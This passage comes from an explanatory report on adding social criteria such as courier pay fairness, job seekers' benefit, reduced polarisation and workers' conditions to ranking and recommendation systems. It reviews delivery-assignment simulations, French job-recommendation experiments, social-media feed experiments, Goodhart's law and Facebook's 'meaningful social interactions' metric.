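| Gini coefficient | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average work per courier | 2.31 h | 3.26 h | 2.19 h |
| Cost, with FoodMatch as 100 | 100 | 141 | 106 |
| CO₂ emissions | 245 tonnes | 364 tonnes | 239 tonnes |

Both fairer methods removed most of the inequality, and customers would barely have noticed. Deliveries took on average 10 seconds longer with FairFoody than with FoodMatch, and 46 seconds longer with Work4Food. Fewer than 0.3% of orders missed the company's 45-minute limit under any of the three methods. Gupta and colleagues had found an equally clear reduction in their own earlier test, though their figures for city B were somewhat different, with a Gini coefficient of 0.512 for FoodMatch and 0.047 for FairFoody.

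FairFoody's weakness is that couriers worked 41% longer to deliver the same orders, because the software often sent someone from further away. In both studies the platform pays for time, so the longer rides raised couriers' incomes as well as the company's costs. But Gupta and colleagues note that couriers typically get a small fixed fee per order. Under that kind of pay, couriers would earn nothing extra for the longer rides and would probably have to pay for the fuel too.

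Work4Food avoids this and costs only 6% more than FoodMatch, even though its figure includes top-ups and those for FoodMatch and FairFoody do not. If those programs had to offer the same guarantee, Work4Food would be up to 25% cheaper, and FoodMatch would be the most expensive because it leaves so many couriers with little work.

A real company might face a much larger increase than 6%, because the comparison uses the same hourly rate for every method. In city B, ω was about 0.25, so couriers worked only about 15 minutes of each logged-in hour. To guarantee the minimum wage, the platform would have to pay four times the minimum for each hour worked. Nair and colleagues cite Fairwork's finding that no Indian food delivery platform ensured the minimum wage, which suggests actual rates were below that level.

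The same software can also be used to cut the platform's costs instead of guaranteeing workers' pay. When Nair and colleagues set the guarantee to zero in city B, the platform's costs were 20% lower than with FoodMatch, but deliveries took 1 minute 45 seconds longer.

### Turning couriers away

If too many couriers log in, each gets less work, and the platform has to pay more in top-ups. One version of Work4Food limits this cost by refusing some of them. When a courier tries to log in, a statistical model uses their location, their planned hours, the number of couriers already out and the flow of orders to predict how much work they will get. If the predicted work falls short of the guarantee, the software turns the courier away.

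This cut top-ups by up to 70%. In city A, the smallest of the three, average work per courier rose from 1.70 to 1.94 hours, presumably because the average leaves out those who were refused. Deliveries took about 40 seconds longer. Refused couriers earn nothing that day, whereas under the ordinary guarantee they would have earned the minimum wage. Some might still prefer a refusal to a day of waiting for orders that never come, especially if they have other work. But those with no other job would lose their income, while the platform could report that all its couriers earn the minimum wage.

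Another version admits every courier but gives each one a pay guarantee based on the same prediction. Couriers who log in where orders are scarce get a lower guarantee, which may fall below the minimum wage. In city B, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.11 to 0.33, so this version brings back some of the dependence on location that FairFoody was meant to remove.

### Later versions and real use

Later research has developed the idea in several directions, mostly without putting it into practice. *Towards Fairness in Online Service with k Servers* (2023) compared new methods with FairFoody and Work4Food on a small part of the same Indian data, covering 1,034 orders and 650 couriers. *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders* (2025) studies the mathematics of dividing orders so that no courier has to do more than a fair share of the work.

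*A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (2026) describes a 2024 theoretical model by Besbes and colleagues in which workers choose their own schedules. The platform guarantees enough jobs for workers to earn their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept. Flexible schedules are a more realistic assumption than fixed hours, since couriers can usually log off when they like.

*LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a language model to assign drivers to passengers. Its prompt lists each driver's income so far, finished orders and idle time, and instructs the model to treat fairness among drivers as a priority. Engineers can add a criterion this way without redesigning the software. However, the instruction gives fairness no numerical weight, so neither the drivers nor the company can tell how much revenue or waiting time the model will trade for it. The researchers tested income fairness among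 drivers only on a small dataset.

No delivery company appears to have put FairFoody or Work4Food into live use. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), based on fieldwork in India, reports that gig workers still do not believe the apps are fair in pay or in allocating work. Workers and platforms also define fairness differently. A platform may, for example, consider it fair to assign any job within five kilometres. FairFoody's definition, equal income per logged-in hour, came from researchers and political philosophy, and couriers might not choose it.

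The nearest deployed example is in ride-hailing, although it changes drivers' pay and not how they are matched with passengers. In February 2024, Lyft began to guarantee drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026, *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*). If a driver's passengers pay $1,000 after fees and the driver has earned $660, Lyft adds $40. Unlike Work4Food's top-up, the guarantee does not compensate a driver who spends half the day waiting, because it is a share of the fares passengers pay.

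### Recommending jobs that people can get

The best evidence for job seekers comes from *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), in which Bied, Caillou and colleagues worked with the French public employment service on software that recommends vacancies. Most such software predicts clicks, applications or hires. Bied and colleagues wanted the ranking that most benefits the job seeker, so they first had to work out how much a recommendation helps.

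In their model, a vacancy is like a lottery ticket, with a prize (how good the job would be) and a chance of winning (the probability of being hired after applying). Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so people don't apply for everything. The least attractive job worth applying for has a value of

*a* + *b* / *p*

where *p* is the chance of being hired, *b* reflects the costs of applying and being rejected, and *a* depends mainly on how good it is to keep searching. If *p* is 50%, the second term is 2*b*, and if *p* is 2%, it is 50*b*. A long shot therefore has to be a much better job to justify the effort.

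People's tastes also vary in ways the software cannot see, so it can only estimate the probability that someone will apply. If these tastes follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to

chance of being hired after applying × −ln(1 − chance of applying)

Four vacancies for a nurse, with invented numbers, show how this differs from simpler rankings.

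| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of being hired after applying | Chance of both | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous hospital | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Children's ward | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.028 | 0.048 |
| Local clinic | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Night agency | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

A system that ranks jobs by how likely the nurse is to apply puts the famous hospital first, and so does one that ranks them by how much the nurse would like the job. The nurse will probably apply there and almost certainly be rejected. A system that ranks by the chance of being hired after applying puts the night agency first, although the nurse is unlikely to want that job. Multiplying the chance of applying by the chance of being hired after applying gives a better ranking, but it puts the clinic ahead of the children's ward.

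The last error arises because an application shows that a job is worth applying for, but not how worthwhile it is. If the nurse is very likely to apply to the children's ward despite a 4% chance of success, the job must be much better than continuing to search, so the formula gives it extra credit. In practice this adjustment is tiny, because people apply to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they are shown, and at such low rates the formula gives almost the same result as multiplying the chances.

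### Two experiments in France

Bied and colleagues started with two rankings of vacancies. One is based on how well each vacancy matches the job seeker's stated search criteria, such as occupation and location, and uses a simplified version of the employment service's own method. The other uses a neural network trained on past hires to predict who will get which job. The rankings differ greatly. Among roughly 18,900 vacancies in transport and logistics, the vacancy that the network ranked first for a job seeker came on average 2,027th in the ranking by search criteria.

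In March 2022, the researchers emailed about 102,000 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each was randomly assigned to see ten vacancies chosen by one of the two rankings or one of three mixtures. The most successful mixture took a pool of vacancies that did well on at least one ranking, kept the half with the best hiring prospects and ordered those by search criteria. People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen by search criteria alone, and the click rate was 0.64 percentage points higher for the mixture. Job seekers also rated the mixture highest. But its lead over the hiring ranking alone was small compared with the statistical uncertainty, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the mixture was better than both original rankings.

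The researchers then built new rankings and tested them in June 2023 on 30,973 of the 150,000 people they had invited. One ranking predicted applications. Another, Vadore.2, predicted hires but also used the search criteria and the predicted chance of applying. People applied to about twice as many of the vacancies from these two rankings as from the ranking by search criteria.

To compare all six rankings, Bied and colleagues estimated both chances for each recommended vacancy and calculated the value of showing it. They also identified the ten highest-value vacancies for each person. The last column below gives each ranking's average value as a share of that best possible result.

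| What the ranking uses | Chance of applying | Chance of being hired after applying | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| Predicted hires (a standard method, XGBoost) | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61% |
| Predicted hires (original network) | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with search criteria | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
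| Vadore.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |

The ranking by applications did well despite the theoretical argument against it. Bied and colleagues caution that this might not hold where recommendations more strongly affect what people apply for. Giving the search criteria more influence, as in the mixture with Vadore.2, lowered the value from 91% to 73%.

These percentages are the model's estimates, and nobody measured whether the participants were better off. The estimates of hiring chances are based on the outcomes of only 1,752 applications. Only Vadore.2's score clearly predicted those outcomes, so a measure built partly from that score was likely to favour Vadore.2. The figures for clicks and applications are more reliable because they record what people did. Hires were too rare to distinguish the rankings. There were only three in the first experiment, and the second showed only a weak sign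 of an advantage for the mixture with Vadore.2.

The model also assumes that people do not change their standards when the recommendations improve. If they expect better vacancies to keep arriving, they can be choosier. Bied and colleagues show that this would reduce the gain from a good recommender but not turn it into a loss.

### How much pay counts

Two of the six rankings give pay a fixed weight. One ranks vacancies by search criteria, and the other, the mixture, takes vacancies that rank well under Vadore.2 and reorders them by the same criteria. The search-criteria score is a weighted sum of how well the vacancy matches each thing the job seeker wants or can offer.

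| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.332 |
| Skills | 0.332 |
| Location | 0.100 |
| Pay | 0.066 |
| Working hours | 0.033 |
| Type and length of contract | 0.003 |
| Diploma, driving licence, languages and experience | 0.033 each |

Pay, hours and contract together make up about a tenth of the total. The pay item compares the vacancy with the lowest wage the job seeker said they would accept, so it measures whether the pay is acceptable rather than how good it is. No item covers health insurance, paid leave or other benefits. Being permanent rather than temporary can add at most 0.003 to a vacancy's total, which will rarely change the order.

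Job seekers seem to care more about pay than these weights imply. Bied and colleagues also estimated job seekers' own weights from one week of applications by transport and logistics workers in 2019. Pay counted somewhat more than skills and about 40% as much as occupation, compared with 20% in the official weights. The estimates are imprecise and cover a single sector, but they suggest that an employment service could base such weights on evidence instead of its staff's judgment.

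The models behind the other four rankings take the advertised wage as one of many inputs and learn how much it helps predict a hire or an application, so pay has no fixed weight. Higher pay can make a job seeker more likely to apply, but it may also attract more competitors and reduce that person's chance of being hired. A ranking that predicts hires might therefore place a vacancy lower because it pays well.

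The value of showing a vacancy reflects pay and benefits only as far as they affect whether people apply. A hospital that advertises good leave and then refuses to grant it is therefore given the same value as one that advertises the same leave and grants it.

### Replayed orders and real people

The courier studies and the job studies also differ in how they tested their software. The courier studies, by Gupta and colleagues and by Nair and colleagues, used replays, which are simulations that repeated the recorded orders, the couriers' logged-in hours and the cooking times, and changed only which courier got each order. Every program therefore faced the same week in the same city, so differences in the results came from the programs and not from events such as bad weather or a football match. A replay can cover a whole city, and no courier loses income if a program works badly.

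However, the couriers in a replay cannot react. They accept every order, no matter how far away the restaurant is, and log off at the recorded time regardless of what they have earned. This matters most for Work4Food, because a guaranteed wage gives people a reason to log in for longer. Suppose the ten couriers in the earlier example log in for 12 hours each instead of 10. There are still only 40 hours of work, but the platform now owes the minimum wage for 120 hours, and its cost rises from 10,000 to 12,000. It can pay the difference or turn couriers away.

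Evidence from Lyft suggests such a response is likely. Li and colleagues estimate that drivers' weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3% after the change. These figures cannot be applied directly to the example, because they exclude waiting time between trips and because Lyft also began showing drivers what each passenger had paid. But they make it hard to defend the assumption that couriers' hours would stay the same.

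The French experiments randomly assigned rankings to real job seekers and recorded their choices, so they can show that one ranking led to more applications than another. Because every participant received recommendations, the experiments cannot show whether either ranking was better than none. About a fifth of the people invited took part, and they may have been keener than the rest.

Bied and colleagues ranked vacancies separately for each person, so competition could also change the results if the service used the software for everyone. If it sent the same vacancy to 500 nurses, each would have a much smaller chance of getting the job than the model predicted. The researchers suggest adding a step that limits how often the software recommends each vacancy. Courier software already handles this kind of competition because it gives each order to only one person.

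The same competition makes a field experiment with couriers harder to design. If a company used Work4Food for a random half of the couriers in a city, any order assigned to one half would be unavailable to the other, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The company would have to switch whole cities or alternate between methods each week. Couriers might not have time to change their hours within a week, so a test of the guarantee's full cost would probably need several cities and a few months.

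## Does ranking by social values cost a platform attention or revenue?

If software already ranks items to get as much as possible of some quantity, and predicts that quantity correctly, any other ranking must get less of it. The jacket shop, for example, earned 8 cents less per display after it replaced jacket A with jacket B. But a platform's income may not fall if its formula measures something else. X's formula adds up predicted likes, replies and other actions, whereas much of X's income comes from advertising. A ranking with a lower score could leave that income unchanged or even raise it, so someone has to measure the effect of a social criterion on income.

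Most field experiments on this question took place on social media and concerned civic values, such as less hostility between political parties. They apply to workers' conditions only by analogy. Social media users may react to the hostility they see in a post, but shoppers can't see what a machinist earns, so a labour criterion would affect them mainly through the price, quality and fit of the products it moves up the list. The experiments do show what can happen when a platform departs from its usual ranking, though many measured time on the site rather than revenue or profit.

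### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The broadest test began as a competition in which researchers proposed less divisive ways to rank posts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two rankers of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the platform's top 30 to 50 posts, then reordered them, removed some or added others. A control group kept the ordinary feed.

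Two of the rankers only reordered posts. One raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other also lowered posts with insults or outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as posts showing liberals with conservative views. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last inserted stories from 95 news sources, raising news to as much as 15% of the feed.

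Across the five rankers, an index of affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party's supporters and attachment to one's own) fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. The gap between how warmly participants rated the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction offset roughly two and a half years of growth.

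*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports that participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Each change is less than 25 seconds, and the researchers don't know why time on X increased. They conclude that we can't assume every platform is already on the Pareto frontier between what is good for business and what is good for society. The result for X supports this conclusion, but lingering on a post is only one of the fifteen actions in X's formula, so people may have stayed longer while doing less of something else that X wants.

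The ranker that sought approval from both parties did not follow this pattern. It reduced time spent on X and had no detectable effect on the other two platforms. A platform therefore can't rely on a general estimate of how prosocial ranking affects time spent, because the effect depends on the ranker and the site.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four survey questions. The news ranker (0.068) and the stereotype ranker (0.064) caused most of this decline. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, perhaps in place of posts they valued. The ranker that moved constructive posts up the feed and insults down caused no significant decline, yet it reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, almost as much as the news ranker's 0.044. On these figures it looks like the best trade-off for a platform, although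 the experiment was too small to establish with confidence that one ranker is better than another.

Other research is mixed on whether people like such feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. It reports that two alternatives to engagement ranking gave people a positive experience and less contentious content. One showed the newest posts first, and the other limited the influence of a few extreme, prolific users. But the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes research in which people rated an engagement-based feed as more "insightful" than the alternatives, even though it left them with less accurate beliefs.

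### When "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

The Challenge built on two shorter experiments on X, in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had a language model check each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts down for a randomly chosen half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of half the participants. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline with no changes.

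People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

The first version of the paper reported no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or shares, and suggested that any real effect would be small, but the data don't establish that. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and shared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These are falls of about a sixth and more than a third, which would concern a platform. They weren't statistically significant because people's habits vary so much that chance could produce such gaps in a study of this size. A larger study might have found that they were real.

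The paper changed before it appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that, in the published results, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. The reaction rate can rise while total reactions fall. For example, someone who goes from liking 4% of 100 posts to liking 4.2% of 90 posts gives about 3.8 likes instead of four. A company that sells adverts between posts will care more about the ten missing posts than about the higher rate.

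An exploratory result in the first version may help explain why the loss wasn't larger. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If this is generally true, a feed that replaces hostile political posts with moderate ones should lose little engagement, while one that replaces political posts with holiday photographs could lose more.

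The experiment on X and the Challenge thus point in opposite directions on time spent. They tested different rankers and ran for very different periods. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a week of altered feeds captures only their first reaction. Some large changes seem to have no effect on time spent. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that in 2020 researchers cut Facebook posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 people, who spent as long on the site as before.

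### From time to advertising revenue

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from an experiment that also counted adverts. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people and, for six weeks, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them. The extension hid anything that a model predicted at least three in ten readers would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, which was about 7% of what people would otherwise have seen.

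Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, more than three times the fall in the Challenge. Adverts fell by much more than time did. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others using the researchers' 2022 advertising prices.

| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Change in adverts seen per person per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.5 (−6%) |
| Price of 1,000 adverts | $6.72 | $1.74 |
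| Revenue lost per person per day | 1.5 cents | 0.09 cents |
| Rise in advert prices that would make up the loss | 37% | 6% |

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the total loss at $440 for all participants over the six weeks, or about 60 cents each. Measuring only time spent would have badly underestimated the loss on Facebook, so the Challenge's small changes in time spent are not a reliable measure of the effect on revenue.

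It is uncertain whether advertisers would pay more to appear in a less toxic feed. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers worried about appearing beside offensive posts. The average price of 1,000 adverts fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then recovered to $2.23 in 2024. The researchers infer from this that advertisers respond only weakly to toxicity. That seems to understate the response, since a 61% fall in prices would badly hurt a company that depends on adverts, though toxicity may not have been the main cause.

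People whose feeds hid toxic posts also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. Some of the time the altered platforms lost therefore went to their competitors. A platform that acts alone probably loses more than it would if its rivals made the same change. A shop that ranks by working conditions could have the same problem if customers can easily find the cheapest jacket at another shop.

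Lost clicks do not necessarily mean that users are worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts, as one would expect if they disliked such posts. There was no such difference for profane posts.

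However, a change that sounds good for users can also harm them. Much of the same team hid toxic posts again, this time on Facebook, X and Reddit, and measured mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among those whose feeds hid toxic posts, compared with the others. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of ordinary posts at random had no such effect, so disruption to the feed doesn't explain the harm. People also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than celebrities or organisations. The researchers suggest that even a rude post can tell people what those around them are thinking about.

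Demoting a jacket made under poor working conditions is unlikely to make anyone lonely. But the loneliness result was the opposite of what most people would have guessed, and it would not have shown up in measures of time spent or revenue. A platform that adds a social criterion should therefore also survey its users about their well-being.

### Feeds that users set themselves

A platform could avoid imposing a criterion on people who don't want it by letting each person choose. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring, equality, tradition, wealth and pleasure. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and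 the software ranks posts by this sum:

score = Σ (user's weight for value *i* × strength of value *i* in the post)

Suppose a post about a couriers' strike scores 5 for equality, 2 for caring and 3 for wealth. For a user whose weights on those values are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the post's total is 5 + 1 − 1.5 = 4.5. For a user who cares only about wealth, with a weight of 1, the total is 3. X's own formula is also a weighted sum, but it uses predicted actions instead of expressed values.

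The language model's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a single person's scores typically were. In the first user study, 141 people answered a questionnaire about their values and then saw pairs of feeds made from their own posts on X. One feed kept X's order, and the other put posts that expressed one of their top values first. They identified the reordered feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another study, 250 people set the weights themselves and recognised their feed 63.4% of the time. Those who changed one weight recognised it 72.6% of the time and those who changed more did so 61.5% of the time, so people find it harder to see the effect of several weights at once.

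These studies measured whether people noticed the difference, not whether they stayed longer or saw more adverts. However, among 47 people who could adjust all the weights, the order they created had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06, where 1 means identical and −1 reversed). Such a ranking ignores X's predictions about which posts are engaging. If those predictions are any good, it would on average replace the posts X expects to be most engaging with typical posts from the same pool. A platform could reduce the loss of engagement by giving predicted engagement its own weight.

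In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users because engagement is at best an indirect sign of the values people say they hold. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in people's ordinary feeds, while the feeds people designed gave more space to concern for others.

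In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer a much longer list of values. They began with 145 from six published lists and reduced these to 78 by removing those that a single post cannot express and merging those that tended to appear in the same posts. Users can raise or lower the weight of any value, and a language model rates each post as expressing it strongly, weakly or not at all. The model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a value was present.

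Twelve people tried both one of the original lists and the full library, and ten preferred the library. In a larger experiment, 257 people spent ten minutes adjusting their feeds, 44 of them with all 78 values in the library. The number of values available affected how much weight people gave each one. People given a single list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, but those with the full library gave it 0.07 and apparently used more specific values, such as tolerance and compassion, instead. A setting for workers' conditions might therefore get much less weight as one of 78 options than as one of five.

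It would also need different data. Both systems rate what a post expresses, so a restaurant's post falsely claiming that it treats couriers well would still score highly for caring.

Optional settings would cost a shop little and do little for workers, because few visitors would use them. Suppose one in ten visitors to the jacket shop chooses a labour weight of 0.2 and the rest leave it at zero. That one visitor sees jacket B, and the other nine see jacket A. Average profit per display falls from 80 cents to 79.2, and the average labour score rises from 0.20 to 0.27. If every visitor used the weight, the score would be 0.90.

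Several members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create such feeds. It should give better evidence about what people do when they pick their own feed and keep it for months.

### From revenue to profit

Even if revenue does not fall, a new ranking can reduce profit by raising costs. Participants in the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day. At a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent per post, labelling the posts one person sees with a language model would cost about 1.6 cents a day. In the study that counted adverts, Twitter earned roughly 1.5 cents a day from the adverts each person saw in the browser. A platform would pay much less than 1.6 cents per person, because it could label each post once and reuse the label for everyone who sees it.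 A shop could likewise reuse a factory's labour score for every customer, but it would first have to pay for the audit or get the supplier to pay.

A shop's profit can also fall while its sales stay the same. Suppose two jackets sell for $60 each, and every visitor has a 10% chance of buying whichever one they see. The first comes from a factory with low wages and earns the shop $8. The second comes from a factory that pays more and earns the shop $6. Showing the second jacket leaves expected sales at $6 per display but cuts expected profit from 80 cents to 60. A report that the new ranking had no effect on sales would be true but would leave out this loss.

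No retailer or delivery company appears to have published a live test that ranked items by workers' conditions and measured sales or margin. The Fair Trade experiment changed labels and prices, not the order in which shoppers saw the coffees, and the 6% cost of Work4Food's guarantee comes from replayed orders. The carbon study by Vestrum and colleagues used old reviews and measured accuracy rather than money. Spotify's live test shows that a company can promote chosen items without losing listening time, but nothing suggests that Spotify chose the tracks for their musicians' pay.

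### When promotion is nearly free

Without such a test, theory can still show when the cost should be low. The cost depends largely on how similar customers' tastes are. Suppose a shop has 100 visitors and two jackets, an ordinary one and one from a factory with good conditions, and earns $10 from selling either. Each visitor has a 10% chance of buying the jacket they prefer and a 6% chance of buying the other. The shop shows each visitor one jacket and wants to show the fairer one to at least a minimum share of visitors.

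| Share of displays for the fairer jacket | Profit if everyone prefers the ordinary jacket | Profit if half prefer each |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $100 | $100 |
| At least 50% | $80 | $100 |
| At least 60% | $76 | $96 |

If 100 visitors are evenly split between the two jackets, requiring the shop to show the fairer one to at least 50% of them costs nothing, because it would do so anyway. A 60% minimum means showing ten people the jacket they like less, at a cost of 40 cents each. If all 100 visitors prefer the less fair jacket, the 60% minimum means showing 60 people the jacket they like less.

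The choice of those ten people can also disadvantage new visitors. Suppose ten of the visitors who prefer the ordinary jacket are new, and the software, which has no data on them, estimates the same 8% chance of a sale for either jacket. It will switch these ten to the other jacket first, because the predicted loss is zero. The shop still loses $4, and newcomers get all the worse recommendations.

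In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024), Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg study how fairness to items affects users, with a mathematical model and a prototype that recommends scientific preprints. In their model, fairness to items need not make recommendations worse when users' preferences are diverse, but users whose preferences the system misjudges can get especially poor recommendations. The paper considers how well each item fares, but not the treatment of the people who made it. How much a labour criterion harms recommendations also depends on whether good employers make a wide enough range of products. If they make only expensive linen suits, a shop that favours them will have little to offer someone who wants a cheap T-shirt.

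A short test could miss the largest cost. Suppose the new ranking immediately lowers profit per visitor by 4% and also makes customers 1% less likely to return each month. The drop in returning customers would be hard to detect after four weeks. After a year, the shop would have 11% fewer of those customers than under the old ranking, and its profit from them would be almost 15% lower. The new ranking could equally make customers more likely to return, if they came to trust the shop more. To measure the long-term effect, the shop would have to keep a random group of customers on the old ranking for many months and compare the profit from the two groups, including customers who had stopped coming.

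## How do sellers, platforms and workers respond once a social criterion counts?

People have little reason to tamper with a labour score until it affects someone's income. Once a shop ranks by the score, a factory manager can win orders by treating workers better or by appearing to, and the appearance often costs less. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, three of which can operate even if every factory is honest.

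### Four ways a measure can fail

Every score contains some error, so a shop that picks the factories with the highest scores partly selects for errors in their favour, a problem called regressional Goodhart. If factories' true conditions vary as much as auditors' errors do, and both follow a bell curve, a factory that scores 0.3 above average in one audit is on average only 0.15 above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to pull each score back towards the average. The correction is smaller for a factory with more audits. Five independent audits that average 0.2 above the mean count as about 0.17, so a factory with those results should rank above the one with a single audit at 0.3.

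In extremal Goodhart, the measure follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Among factories where people work 50 to 80 hours a week, shorter hours are generally a sign of better working conditions. A shop that keeps promoting whichever factory has the shortest hours may end up promoting one that offers 15 hours a week, too few to live on.

Causal Goodhart occurs when whoever uses a measure intervenes to change it and breaks its link with the goal. Well-run factories might tend to have a complaints hotline because their managers want to hear about problems. If the shop pays for a hotline in every factory, they all meet a criterion that checks for one, but managers who ignored complaints before can go on ignoring them.

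Adversarial Goodhart involves people with goals of their own, such as a manager who falsifies time cards. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

How much harm comes from optimizing a flawed measure of working conditions depends on the kind of error in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimizing a measure strongly can make the true goal worse when very large errors are fairly common. Falsified records can produce errors that large, for example by giving a factory with locked fire exits a perfect score.

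### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's News Feed is the best-documented case of a company building a social goal into its ranking. In January 2018, Facebook announced that the feed would do more to connect people and would show less media to consume alone (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a further motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

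Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Performing Platform Governance* quotes an internal definition that starts from all interactions between two different users, which includes arguments as well as friendly exchanges. Metz reports for CNN, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, that staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful, and used past experiments to predict how much extra likes and comments would increase people's own posting. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment (roughly five words or more) earned 30. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

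If the multiplier for friends is 1, a holiday photograph with 80 likes from friends earns 80 points. A news story earns 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points when ten strangers each post one full-sentence insult under it.

Facebook more or less told publishers how to adapt when it announced that pages whose posts started conversations between friends would lose less reach, in a statement quoted in Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed* (2018). That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Political parties told Facebook's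 researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%.

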